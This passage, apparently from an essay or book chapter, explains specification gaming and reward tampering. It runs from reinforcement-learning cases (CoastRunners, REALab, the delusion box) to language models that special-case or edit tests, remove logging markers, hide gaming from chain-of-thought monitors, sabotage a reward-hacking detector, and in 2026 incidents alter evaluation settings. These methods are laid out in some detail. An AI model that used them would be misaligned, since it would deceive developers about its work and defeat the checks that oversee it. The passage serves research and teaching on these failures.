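In reinforcement learning, the best-known loophole comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that OpenAI included in an internal benchmark. Most people take the goal to be finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and doesn't directly reward progress around the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) explains that the researchers assumed the points would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race.

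The trained agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing its movement to hit them just as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored 20% more on average than human players, and more than was possible by completing the course normally.

Some invented numbers show why. Suppose that each target is worth 10 points, a circle takes five seconds, and finishing the race earns 100 points. The boat then completes 12 circles in a minute and earns

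12 × 3 × 10 = 360 points,

against 100 for finishing. Raising the prize to 400 would make finishing the better choice in a one-minute run, but circling earns 6 points a second and would overtake it after 67 seconds. A prize that the boat can win once will always lose to targets that it can hit indefinitely, if the run is long enough.

Designers wanted a simulated robot arm to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one. According to Krakovna and colleagues, the reward was the height of the red block's bottom face while the arm wasn't touching the block. The arm flipped the red block over, so its bottom face pointed upwards. If the blocks are equally tall and we ignore the studs, this earns the same reward as stacking them, because either way the red block's bottom face is one block's height above the table.

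Krakovna and colleagues suggest requiring that the red block's top face be above its bottom face and that its bottom face line up with the top face of the blue block. Both conditions are obvious once someone has seen the flipped block. Adding them changes the objective but not the simulator or the recording of rewards, so under the repair test the case counts as an objective loophole.

### Reward shaping

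The Lego task rewarded height because stacking is hard to learn from a reward for success alone. An untrained policy might move the arm at random for a very long time before one block landed on the other, and until then every attempt would receive zero reward. Designers therefore often add smaller rewards for progress toward the goal, which is called reward shaping.

Krakovna and colleagues describe the CoastRunners targets as a shaping reward too. This is slightly inaccurate, because the points were the game's own score and OpenAI hadn't added them to guide the boat. But it is useful to think of finishing the race as the real task and the targets as encouragement along the way.

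A bonus for progress can change which policy is best. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) describes an agent learning to ride a simulated bicycle to a destination. The agent received a bonus for moving closer but no penalty for moving away, and it learned to ride in circles.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses are safe. The designer first gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which might be higher for states closer to the goal. Moving from state s to state s′ then earns

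bonus = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ, as before, discounts later rewards. Ng and colleagues proved that adding this bonus never changes which policy is best, whatever the potentials are.

The reason is that the agent has to pay back what it gains. Take two places, A with potential 0 and B with potential 10, and let γ be 0.9. Going from A to B earns 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. Returning to A earns 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10, but this comes one step later and so counts for only −9. The round trip is worth exactly nothing. Over a whole run through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted bonuses are

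(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, as do all the later ones, and only −Φ(s₀) remains. That depends on where the agent started and not on anything it did. (If runs can end, the designer has to set the potential of every final state to zero, or an agent could profit from where it stops.)

Suppose the boat's designers had replaced the target points with a potential that rises by 10 at each marker along the course. The boat would still earn points immediately for moving forward, but it would lose the 10 points from a marker if it circled back past it. Over a whole run, the total reward of different policies would differ only by the 100 points for finishing.

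Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that any other kind of added bonus can make a worse policy earn the most reward unless the designer knows more about the environment. Many such bonuses are harmless in a particular task, but their formula alone doesn't guarantee that.

The theorem guarantees that a potential-based bonus leaves the best policy under the original reward unchanged, even if that reward is flawed. If height is the whole objective in the Lego task, flipping the block is as good as stacking it, and the bonus won't change that. The guarantee also concerns only the best policy, which training may never find.

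### When a proxy is hackable

Designers usually can't write down exactly what they want, so they optimise a proxy, a simpler reward that stands in for the true one. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when this is safe. They call two reward functions hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

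J₁ and J₂ are the average total rewards that a policy earns under the two reward functions. If one is the proxy and the other is the true reward, switching from π to π′ raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. A pair of reward functions is unhackable if no such switch exists.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each truly worth 1 point. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning both other rooms. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, provided the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. This proxy sometimes gives equal reward to outcomes whose true rewards differ, but it never ranks a worse outcome above a better one.

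This changes if the robot can randomize its actions. Suppose one policy always cleans only the attic, while another cleans the attic nine times out of ten and always cleans the kitchen. The first earns 1 point on the proxy and has a true value of 1. The second earns 0.9 on the proxy and has a true value of 1.9. Moving from the second to the first raises the proxy score and nearly halves the true value, so the proxy and true reward are now a hackable pair.

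Their main theorem generalises this to any set of policies that includes every small variation on some policy, such as the set of all randomised policies. On such a set, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all the policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two functions gives every policy the same score. The proof relies on a policy's average reward being a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. If the policies are points on a map, each reward function is a slope that rises steadily in one direction. When the two directions differ even slightly, some step on the map raises the proxy reward and lowers the true one. Potential-based shaping remains unhackable because it shifts every policy's total reward by the same −Φ(s₀), which leaves the ranking unchanged.

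Considering only policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy, or nearly deterministic, doesn't help, because these sets also contain small variations in every direction. But Skalse and colleagues proved that a finite set of policies that don't all behave alike always has a useful unhackable proxy, even one that ranks the policies differently from the true reward by treating some as equal.

The theorem shows only that some change of policy would raise the proxy score and lower the true one. An optimizer may never make that change, so training on an imperfect proxy won't necessarily go wrong. A cleaning robot that fully maximised the reward for the attic and the bedroom would clean both and earn at least 2 of the 3 points possible under the true reward. The definition is also symmetric, so it counts policies with a low proxy score and a high true one. Skalse and colleagues concede that these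 matter less, since a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to stumble on a solution to climate change. Nearly every proxy is hackable in this sense, so we can't use the label to tell the CoastRunners score from a reward that works well in practice.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a later definition, from Laidlaw and colleagues, that tries to do that. It starts from a reference policy under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated. The proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy. For CoastRunners, the reference could be ordinary human play, where better racers presumably also hit more targets. The policy that scores the most points never finishes the race, so it does worse than ordinary players and the score is hackable. The cleaning robot's two-room proxy would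 not count as hackable if the reference policy cleaned one room at random.

### Code that only passes its tests

For a language model that writes code, the proxy is often a set of tests, and the simplest loophole is to write the expected answers into the program. If a test checks that a function returns 5 for the input 2, the program can simply return 5 whenever the input is 2. This is hard to count in ordinary benchmarks because a program can pass the tests without solving the problem.

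*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) removes the doubt by making honest success impossible. It takes tasks from two coding benchmarks, LiveCodeBench (self-contained programming puzzles) and SWE-bench (repairs to real software projects), and uses a language model to alter the tests so that they contradict the written specification. In the "one-off" version, one test requires a wrong answer. In the "conflicting" version, the original test stays and a copy requires a different result for the same input. A program that follows the specification fails either way, so any program that passes has violated it. Zhong and colleagues discarded any altered SWE-bench task that the official solution or an unchanged program could pass. This left 349 SWE-bench tasks in each version, along with 103 from LiveCodeBench.

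The models could read and edit the tests and submit up to ten times. Their instructions were not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if they found a faulty one. OpenAI's GPT-5 still passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. Within SWE-bench, the models violated the specification more often on tasks that were easier in their original form, perhaps because finding a shortcut in a large project also takes skill.

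These rates combine different mechanisms. Some models edited the tests, which is measurement tampering. Others special-cased the tested input, or had the program count its calls so that it could return two different outputs for the same input. Both are objective loopholes, because the program returns the output the test requires, and the fault lies in that requirement. A fourth method was to return an object that compares as equal to anything. This is closer to tampering, since the submitted code takes over the comparison, and a test that first converted the object to plain text would defeat it. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, Anthropic's Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited tests, while GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3 used all four methods. On the one-off tasks, OpenAI's models mostly special-cased, so most of GPT-5's 76% came from loopholes.

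Violation rates depended heavily on what the models could see and do. Hiding the tests brought violations close to zero but also reduced honest success on the original tasks. Making the tests read-only restored honest success and prevented edits, but models could still special-case them. Allowing several submissions instead of one raised the average success rate on the original SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%, and violations on the conflicting ones from 33% to 38%. Zhong and colleagues also gave models a phrase they could use to end the task and ask for human help. With this option, GPT-5's violation rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, while Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less.

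More recent models still special-case tests. In November 2026, Ghosh (2026) ran three of Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models on the LiveCodeBench tasks for *Truthgate*. Sonnet 5.5 passed 21.7% of the impossible tasks, Opus 5.5 passed 2.8% and Haiku 5.5 passed 1.7%. The models were free to edit the tests, but every pass came from special-casing, so these figures measure only how often the models exploited the loophole in the objective. Sonnet passed 43% of the one-off tasks, but no model passed a conflicting task, which a single special case can't satisfy. Ghosh allowed three submissions and gave the models tools, whereas Zhong and colleagues' main LiveCodeBench results came from models without tools, so the two sets of rates don't show a trend.

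### Ambiguous instructions and the chess engine

The rates Zhong and colleagues measured also depended on the wording of the prompt. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 violated the specification 92% of the time under the loosest prompt, which was to follow the specification and pass all the tests. The rate fell to 1% under the strictest, which was to stop if the tests were flawed and not to tailor the code to them. The loose prompt's two instructions are incompatible, so a model that satisfies the tests has arguably obeyed half of what it was told, but the same defense doesn't apply under the strict prompt.

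Hoang (2026) found a similar effect in chess in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, which repeats an experiment by Dean Valentine. In the experiment, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has access to Stockfish, a powerful chess engine, and plays one game as White against a strong chess program. The prompt describes the game as an evaluation of "your ability to play chess", and only a win scores. In Hoang's replication, Astra used Stockfish in all 20 games, won 19, drew one, and never mentioned the engine in its final answer.

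Hoang doubted that this was plainly cheating, since OpenAI trains Astra to use tools and the model could take "your ability" to include them. So Hoang linked the phrase to a short file defining it as what the model can do through its own knowledge, understanding and reasoning. The file didn't mention engines or forbid any tool. Astra read it at the start of each of five games, never used the engine and lost all five. Hoang then tried 41 shorter wordings three times each and ran the five most promising again in ten new games.

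| Wording | Games in which Astra used the engine |
|---|---|
| "your ability", undefined | 20 of 20 |
| "your own ability", with the full definition | 0 of 5 |
| "your own reasoning" instead of "your ability" | 1 of 10 |
| Definition: "Own reasoning." | 0 of 10 |
| Definition: "Your own reasoning." | 0 of 10 |
| Definition: "Your own ability means reasoning." | 0 of 10 |
| Definition: "Your own knowledge." | 3 of 10 |

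The samples are small. A model that used the engine in 45% of games would have about a 5% chance of not using it in any of five games. But the three wordings with no engine use in ten games support the same conclusion, and the difference from 20 out of 20 is too large to be due to chance.

The best argument for Hoang's reading is that the scoring never changed, so an engine-assisted win would have earned full marks under every wording. A model optimizing only for score would have ignored the definition. Astra gave up an almost certain win because of a few words about the test's purpose. However, a model that had inferred the purpose from the start might also use an engine when the wording was vague and stop when it was explicit. Astra's failure to mention the engine fits this second account slightly better, although a model that treated the engine as a legitimate tool might not mention it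 either. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Asking the model in a separate conversation whether using an engine would be acceptable under the original prompt would help.

Ambiguity can't explain all the violations in ImpossibleBench, either. Under the same strict LiveCodeBench prompt that lowered GPT-5's violation rate to 1%, o3 still violated the specification 33% of the time, so models differ in how they treat an instruction even when it is clear. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, strict wording lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%.

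Under NIST's standard, a solution is invalid if it violates the evaluator's intent, so all 20 engine-assisted games are invalid as measures of chess ability, whatever Astra thought it was doing. They are also specification gaming in the sense used for evolved creatures, which had no instructions to misread. Whether Astra misunderstood its instructions matters for predicting what it will do next and for choosing a remedy, since clearer wording should be enough to fix a misunderstanding.

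Clearer wording also has limits. Replying to Hoang, Brendan Long pointed out that an experimenter can try many phrasings and see which works, but someone relying on a model needs to know beforehand that it will do what they mean. Hoang already knew exactly which behaviour to rule out.

### Revising objectives by trial and error

People who use AlphaEvolve to search for mathematical constructions often don't have that advantage. Bäuerle, Connors and colleagues (2026), in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, followed 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. The mathematicians typically launched a short exploratory run, looked at what scored well, changed the objective and started again. They committed to runs of several days only once the set-up seemed sound.

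Gaming was a frequent reason for these revisions. One participant said that often, when the search seemed to be doing well, "it was cheating". Another reported that a program had defined its own type of list and redefined its length. If an evaluator scores an answer by its length, such a program can return any number as the length. As with the objects programmed to test as equal to anything, the fix belongs in the code that reads the answer, so this example is closer to tampering than to a loophole. AlphaEvolve can't edit the evaluation function, but its programs still determine what that function receives.

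Other revisions were meant to give the search more guidance, as reward shaping does. One mathematician wanted to slice every edge of a shape with as few hyperplanes as possible (hyperplanes are the higher-dimensional counterparts of flat planes). Counting the hyperplanes in complete solutions didn't show whether the search was getting closer, so the mathematician asked about partial scores. The team suggested giving credit for arrangements that slice most of the edges. The mathematician warned that slicing 99% of the edges is a very different problem from slicing them all, and the team proposed a high penalty for each missed edge.

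If the score to minimise is the number of hyperplanes plus a fixed penalty for each missed edge, the penalty needs to be greater than 1. Removing one hyperplane lowers the score by 1, so with a penalty below 1, an arrangement that uses one hyperplane fewer and misses a single edge will score better than a complete solution, and the search will settle on incomplete ones. With a penalty above 1, an incomplete arrangement can't have the best score if one extra hyperplane is always enough to slice any one missed edge, because adding that hyperplane would improve the score. But a very high penalty makes near misses score almost as badly as hopeless attempts, which again weakens the guidance for the search.

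Bäuerle and colleagues built two checks into the system. Users can test an objective on a small scale before running a full search, and a language model reviews the set-up for known kinds of gaming. The model caught common loopholes, but new ones still emerged during the searches. The study relies mainly on interviews, messages and usage records, and it doesn't report how many of the 2,300 experiments involved gaming. It shows that even expert mathematicians working on precisely defined problems often noticed that their objective lacked a requirement only when a program scored well without meeting it.

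## Tampering with the measurement

Measurement tampering makes a program's score false, whereas a program that exploits a loophole leaves the tests unchanged and gets a score that accurately records how it did on them. With enough access, the thermostat that earns points for keeping a room near 70°F could tamper in three ways. It could blow warm air at the thermometer, which changes the observations used to calculate the score. It could rewrite the code that awards the points. Or it could write a higher total directly into the log.

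Each target needs its own defence. A second thermometer on the other side of the room would expose the warm air but not the altered code, and making the code read-only would not protect a log that the thermostat can still write to. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) distinguish only between tampering with the input to the reward function and tampering with the function itself, and they count the function's output as part of the function. Their hypothetical example of the first is a self-driving car that finds a fault in its GPS receiver, uses it to appear to have arrived, and stops driving. Their example of the second, also hypothetical, is an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer and writes its own update to replace its reward function with one that always gives the maximum reward.

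### Evolved programs that changed their own scores

GenProg's deletion of answer files counts as tampering with the scoring code and tests. Lehman and colleagues report that after several generations, many programs suddenly got perfect scores. The experimenters read these programs and found that the code was still plainly broken. One program had deleted the answer files, which gave all its peers perfect scores too.

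Suppose, for example, that GenProg tests 40 programs one after another, and the tenth deletes the files. The first nine get accurate scores, and the other 31 get perfect scores, although 30 of them did nothing unusual. In the next generation all 40 programs score perfectly, so selection becomes random. The program that deleted the files has no advantage over the others with perfect scores, and its descendants may well die out while every score stays perfect. An experimenter who then examined the best programs might find no trace of the cause.

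Restoring the files before each test would protect the other programs. However, only programs that deleted the files would then score perfectly, so selection would spread this behavior through the population.

An older case comes from Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat built around 1980 to discover new concepts and heuristics, or rules of thumb. Eurisko gave each heuristic a number for its worth and used the most valuable ones more. A heuristic gained worth by contributing to valuable discoveries. One that Eurisko had invented soon reached nearly the highest possible worth, and Lenat could not at first see why. When other heuristics made a promising discovery, this one added its own name to the list of discoverers. Eurisko calculated worth correctly but from a false record, so this is tampering with the scorer's input.

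Eurisko was only loosely evolutionary. Its heuristics competed for use and some produced new heuristics, but they did so through deliberate rules for modifying concepts rather than random mutation and selection in a population. The case supports the idea that any search can favour tampering when candidates can change the record of their own merit, but it is weaker evidence about evolutionary algorithms in particular.

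The Darwin Gödel Machine, built in 2025 by the company Sakana AI and academic partners, is closer to ordinary evolution, although a language model writes its variations. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) describes how the system starts with one coding agent, made up of a fixed language model and the software around it. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. That agent studies logs of its own performance, then proposes and codes an improvement to its software. The system tests the new agent on coding problems and archives it if it can still edit code. Over 80 rounds, the success rate on SWE-bench rose from 20% to 50%.

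Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* reports that the system removed logs used to check it, in a side experiment separate from the runs that produced the coding results. The agents sometimes made up the output of tools they had never run. The team wrote a score for this fault, based on markers that appeared in the record when an agent really used a tool, and asked the system to improve the score. Many of the resulting agents addressed the problem. Others removed the markers, despite an explicit instruction not to, and the detection function then reported success. One of these, node 114, got a perfect score by removing the logging. Zhang and colleagues also found that such hacking was more frequent when the agents could see the scoring functions.

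Because the score depended on the markers, the fix is to record tool use in software that the agents can't edit. The team had already prevented agents from changing how the archive worked or how the system chose parents, so no agent could make itself the parent of the next generation.

Sakana AI also reports that an agent faked a log of unit tests it had never run, and calls this hacking. The agent later read the log and concluded that its changes had passed. The fake log misled the agent about its own work, but this is a different fault from tampering, because the coding benchmarks run their own tests and the log would not have raised the benchmark score.

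### The delusion box and corrupted rewards

Theorists described tampering by learning agents well before anyone ran experiments to look for it. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau imagined a "delusion box" between an agent and its environment. The box initially passes everything through unchanged, but at every step the agent can give it a small program that rewrites whatever the environment sends before the agent observes it. The box represents any way an agent might control its own inputs.

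An agent that maximises reward will use the box to give itself the highest reward, 1, at every step. It has to be fairly confident that the box exists, however, since acting on a false belief would waste time. Let P be the probability that it assigns to having a box, and let r be the average reward it can earn without using one. Using the box is worth at least P, because it pays 1 if the box is real. Ignoring the box is worth at most P × r + (1 − P) × 1, which generously assumes that an environment without a box would pay the maximum. The agent therefore uses the box, at the latest, when

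P > P × r + (1 − P), which is the same as P > 1 / (2 − r).

An agent that earns an average reward of 0.5 needs at most 67% confidence, and one that earns 0.9 needs at most 91%. Doing well at the real task raises the threshold, but a threshold still exists for any average reward below 1.

Ring and Orseau compared this agent with three others. An agent that pursues a goal defined by its observations will fake the observations, at least when that is quicker than achieving the goal. An agent that aims to predict its inputs will use the box to make them predictable. Only an agent that seeks knowledge avoids constant use of the box, because it can't learn anything about the outside world from a sequence it wrote itself. These agents are idealised, with more computing power than any real machine could have, and Ring and Orseau offer arguments rather than full proofs. Still, the comparison shows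 that removing the reward signal is not enough to prevent tampering, because the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents tamper without one.

Could an agent that wanted to do the right thing at least recognise a false reward? Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, proved that without further information it can't. They write the reward that the agent observes in state s as

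observed reward = Cₛ(true reward),

where the corruption function Cₛ can differ from state to state. If standing in the shower short-circuits a robot's reward sensor, then C turns every true reward into 1 in the shower and leaves rewards alone everywhere else.

Suppose this robot has 100 steps to divide between showering and baking, and it observes a reward of 1 per step for showering and 0 for baking. These readings may be right, or they may be reversed, so that baking is truly worth 1 and showering 0. The robot observes the same rewards in both cases. If it showers for x steps, it earns x in the first case and 100 − x in the second, so in one of them it earns at most 50. A robot that knew the truth would earn 100. The theorem generalises this example. If any pattern of corruption is possible, every policy's worst-case loss is at least half of the largest loss that any policy could suffer.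 To guarantee a smaller loss, an agent needs some trusted information, such as a set of states where the sensor is known to work, or reports about one state that it can receive while in another.

The later paper by Everitt and colleagues asks when an agent has a reason to tamper with the reward function. In one of its examples, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, and the reward at each step is

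d × (diamonds in the area) + k × (rocks in the area).

The intended values are d = 1 for each diamond in the area and k = −1 for each rock. But each value is set by a tile on the floor, and the agent can switch it between −1 and +1 by walking over the tile. One diamond and two rocks in the area give a reward of −1 under the intended values and 3 when both values are +1. The best policy for an ordinary reinforcement learner is therefore to set both values to +1 and push all the diamonds and rocks into the area.

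One remedy, which goes back to Jürgen Schmidhuber, is to have the agent evaluate every future step by its current reward function. Switching k to +1 then gains nothing, because the current function still penalizes rocks. But this can create a new problem if the current function is wrong. In the example, it initially rewards rocks, and a visit to the user would correct it. An agent that takes into account how changes to its reward function will alter its later actions will avoid the user, because after a correction it would stop gathering rocks. Everitt and colleagues show that the agent can instead plan as if its current function would also govern its later actions. It then has no incentive to avoid the user or to touch the tiles.

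### Environments built to allow tampering

Reinforcement learning researchers normally keep the reward outside the simulated world, where no action can affect it. To test for tampering, they therefore had to build environments in which the agent could alter the reward.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a set of small worlds, each at most ten by ten squares, including one in which an agent waters tomatoes by walking over them. Each watered tomato has a 3% chance of drying out at every step. The agent earns reward for every tomato that looks watered, and all of them look watered to it when it has a bucket over its head. A second score, hidden from the agent, counts the tomatoes that are actually watered.

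Leike and colleagues trained two standard algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps in each world. Both learned to collect the visible reward quite well, but they did badly on the hidden score in the worlds where the two differ. The researchers expected this, since neither algorithm can learn about a score it never receives. They also ask how an agent could know that the bucket isn't an ingenious solution, like turning on a sprinkler that waters all the tomatoes at once. The agent can't know this if it sees only the tomatoes and the reward.

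REALab (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a later platform from DeepMind, represents the reward inside a three-dimensional world as the distance between two blocks on the floor. The system writes each reward by moving one of the blocks, and the agent reads it from their positions. If the agent pushes the block the system moves, it falsifies one reading. If it pushes the other block, the reference point, every later reading is wrong as well.

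In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) trained agents to collect apples. Small apples are worth 1 point each. A large apple behind a locked door is worth 10, but taking it ends the episode, so the best plan is to collect the small apples first. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the reading was ever wrong by more than 10.

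| What the agent learned from | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards shown by the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Rewards that it could not affect | 6% | 14.8 |
| Ratings of its own actions, shown by the blocks | 18% | 13.4 |
| Ratings of separately chosen actions, shown by the blocks | 6% | 13.7 |

The ordinary agent went straight to the blocks, carried them off and ignored the apples, and so observed rewards roughly 300 times larger than an agent could earn without tampering. The 6% in the third row shows that some corruption is accidental, since an agent whose rewards are secure gains nothing by moving a block. Kumar and colleagues say they have no principled way to distinguish active tampering from carelessness, and they recommend comparing both the corruption and the true score with those of a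 baseline agent. By that standard, the ordinary agent's tampering was clearly not accidental.

Uesato and colleagues trained the tampering detector on labelled examples. When they tested it on an ordinary agent that was not used to train it, it missed none of the episodes with tampering. They then used the detector to penalise an agent during training and to end the episode when it detected tampering with high confidence. This made the detector part of the score, so training favoured tampering that it missed. The agent eventually learned to tamper without setting off the detector, and did so in 46% of episodes.

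Their alternative removes the incentive to tamper. A supervisor rates how good an action is, taking its long-term consequences into account, and the agent tries only to get a good rating for its next action. This change alone helps a lot, because the agent no longer gains by walking across the room to reach the blocks. It still tampers when its route to the apples happens to pass the blocks. To address this, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy at each step, carries out one, and learns from the supervisor's rating of the other.

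Suppose collecting an apple deserves a rating of 1, and pushing a block deserves 0 but adds 10 to whatever rating the blocks show. An agent that asks about the action it has just taken will see 1 for the apple and 10 for the push. If it instead takes each action half the time and asks about an independently chosen one, the apple's rating will average 6 (1 after collecting an apple, 11 after pushing a block) and the push's rating will average 5 (0 or 10). The averages differ by 1, which is the true difference, because the false 10 points are equally likely to be added to either rating.

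The result depends on that last condition. If pushing a block raised only the rating for pushing, the push would average 5 and the apple 1, and the agent would learn to push. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that many realistic kinds of tampering break their assumption. The experiment also used a neural network trained on secure rewards as the supervisor, so its estimates of each action's consequences were much more accurate than a person's often would be.

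All of these agents tampered in worlds designed to allow it. Everitt and colleagues wrote in 2019 that reinforcement learning agents mostly lacked the capability for serious tampering, and none of their examples from outside such worlds is a trained agent that altered its own reward. One example is a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code through certain sequences of moves. A capable agent might use it to set its own score. Another is the laboratory rats that pressed a button to stimulate their brains' pleasure centres and forgot to eat. The closest they come to a working system is the hypothesis that social media algorithms influence users' emotions to get more likes. If so, the algorithms affect people's judgement, while the count of likes remains accurate.

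### Language models that can edit their tests

Language models can tamper with their measurements without a specially built environment, because coding agents routinely have access to files, test code and a command line. The models that edited tests in ImpossibleBench used these ordinary tools.

The first well-known experiment was still artificial. *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), by Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic, tested whether a model that had learned mild forms of gaming would go on to serious ones. They trained a model on a series of tasks that rewarded gaming, first for agreeing with a user's political views and later for altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked finished. In a final task, held out of training, the model had access to a copy of the code that computed its reward. It changed the code to raise its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, and in 7 of those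 it also altered the tests that might have revealed the change. A model trained only to be helpful never tampered in 100,000 trials.

At a rate of 45 in 32,768, or about 0.14%, the helpful model would have tampered about 137 times, so chance can't explain the difference. The experiment showed that learning easier kinds of gaming could lead a model to tamper on a task that training had never rewarded. It was weak evidence of how often this would happen in practice, because the researchers had chosen the early tasks to encourage it.

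In June 2025, METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* that models were tampering in ordinary evaluations. OpenAI's o3 gamed its score in 39 of 128 attempts (about 30%) at RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, but in 8 of 1,087 attempts (0.7%) at HCAST, a broader set of mostly software tasks. These counts include other kinds of gaming, such as finding the correct answer in the evaluator's memory, so they don't give a rate for tampering alone. METR suggests the rate was higher on RE-Bench because models could see the scoring code. In one case, o3 was asked to make a program run faster and changed how the evaluation measured time. METR also asked o3 in ten conversations whether such behaviour matched what the user wanted, and it answered no every time.

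*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), by Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, describes this behaviour arising during training, whereas METR had observed it in finished models. OpenAI was training a reasoning model by reinforcement learning on programming tasks, with unit tests as the reward. The model found two ways to get credit without the tests running properly. These worked on nearly every task, so they became widespread as training went on. The model often stated its plan openly in its written reasoning. A second model that read both the reasoning and the actions caught 95% of these cases, while one that saw only the actions caught 60%.

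Baker and colleagues then added the monitor's verdict to the reward. When this pressure was strong, the model kept gaming the tests but stopped mentioning it in its reasoning. This matches what happened with the detector in REALab. A monitor is most useful when its verdict has no effect on the reward, which means developers can't simply train away what it finds.

Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025) examined what else a model learns when tampering earns reward. The researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real programming tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew were vulnerable to cheating. The model learned to cheat, as expected. At about the same point in training, it also did worse on tests of unrelated bad behaviour, including deception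 and cooperation with imaginary attackers. In one test, the researchers asked it to help write software for detecting reward hacking, and in 12% of runs it tried to make the software less effective.

Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting reduced the wider misbehaviour by 75% to 90%, even though the model still cheated. The spread of misbehaviour therefore seems to depend on how the model interprets the cheating, as well as on the reward for it. The researchers supplied the documents and selected vulnerable tasks, so the study doesn't show how often normal training leads to such misbehaviour. But the sabotaged detector would affect measurements of other models in other projects, a form of tampering that GenProg could not have produced.

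In two incidents at OpenAI in July 2026, agents reached beyond the files of a single task. Agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR's investigation, published in August, found that their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored, more than stealing the answers. By OpenAI's account, five agents also ran commands on the company's own research computers that month, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. The changes to the settings count as measurement tampering. Retrieving the grading code doesn't, because it leaves the measurement unaltered, though it may make tampering easier.

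### Whether tampering is only another loophole

GenProg's experimenters did not prohibit tampering with the answer files, just as they did not require a sorted list to contain the original numbers. On this view, both programs exploited a gap in what their designers had specified, and tampering is a loophole in a wider specification that covers the computer as well as the task.

Several formal treatments support this. Everitt and colleagues (2017) model the circling boat in CoastRunners and an agent that hijacks its reward channel the same way, as a difference between observed and true reward. Leike and colleagues classify both the bucket and a small version of the boat race as reward gaming. Everitt and colleagues separated tampering from gaming in 2019, but they concede that nothing in the mathematics of an ordinary environment identifies tampering. In the rocks and diamonds example, the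 floor tiles count as a reward function only because the designers say they do.

How far the damage from tampering spreads depends on what candidates share and how often the experimenters restore it. In GenProg, one deletion made all the scores meaningless. That case fits the usual view that tampering destroys the measurement for every later candidate, whereas a loophole misleads only about the candidate that uses it, but the view isn't true in general. In REALab, pushing one block falsifies a single reading and pushing the other falsifies all the rest. An agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine that removed its markers could pass the change on to its descendants but not to the rest of the archive. A language model that edits the tests in its own temporary copy of a project affects no other candidate's result.

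A better reason to keep the two apart is that a wider specification can be enforced only if the system being optimized can't change whatever checks it. Everitt and colleagues consider a reward function that takes account of everything the agent has ever done. In principle, it could withhold reward from an agent that faked its observations. It could not penalize an agent for replacing the reward function, because the original function would no longer determine the reward. Similarly, adding a test for deleted files to GenProg would not help if a candidate could delete that test too.

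Writing the wider specification would be hard in any case. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tests language models on text versions of the gridworlds without giving them a list of safety rules, partly because there are often too many possible safe actions to list. Restricting access is easier than describing behaviour, because experimenters can store the answers on a separate machine without having to think of every way a program might damage them.

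The difference also affects what experimenters have to do once they discover the problem. When they found the empty list, they could keep their records, add a requirement and score the same outputs again. After the deletion, they had to work out when the files had disappeared before they could trust any scores.

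## Exploiting human raters and models trained to imitate them

A score can be wrong even when the tests, files and logs are intact, because the judge made a mistake. A candidate can deceive a human rater by making a bad result look good, or please the rater with something the designers didn't want, such as praise. If the judge is a model trained on human ratings, a candidate can also exploit errors that the model makes but people don't.

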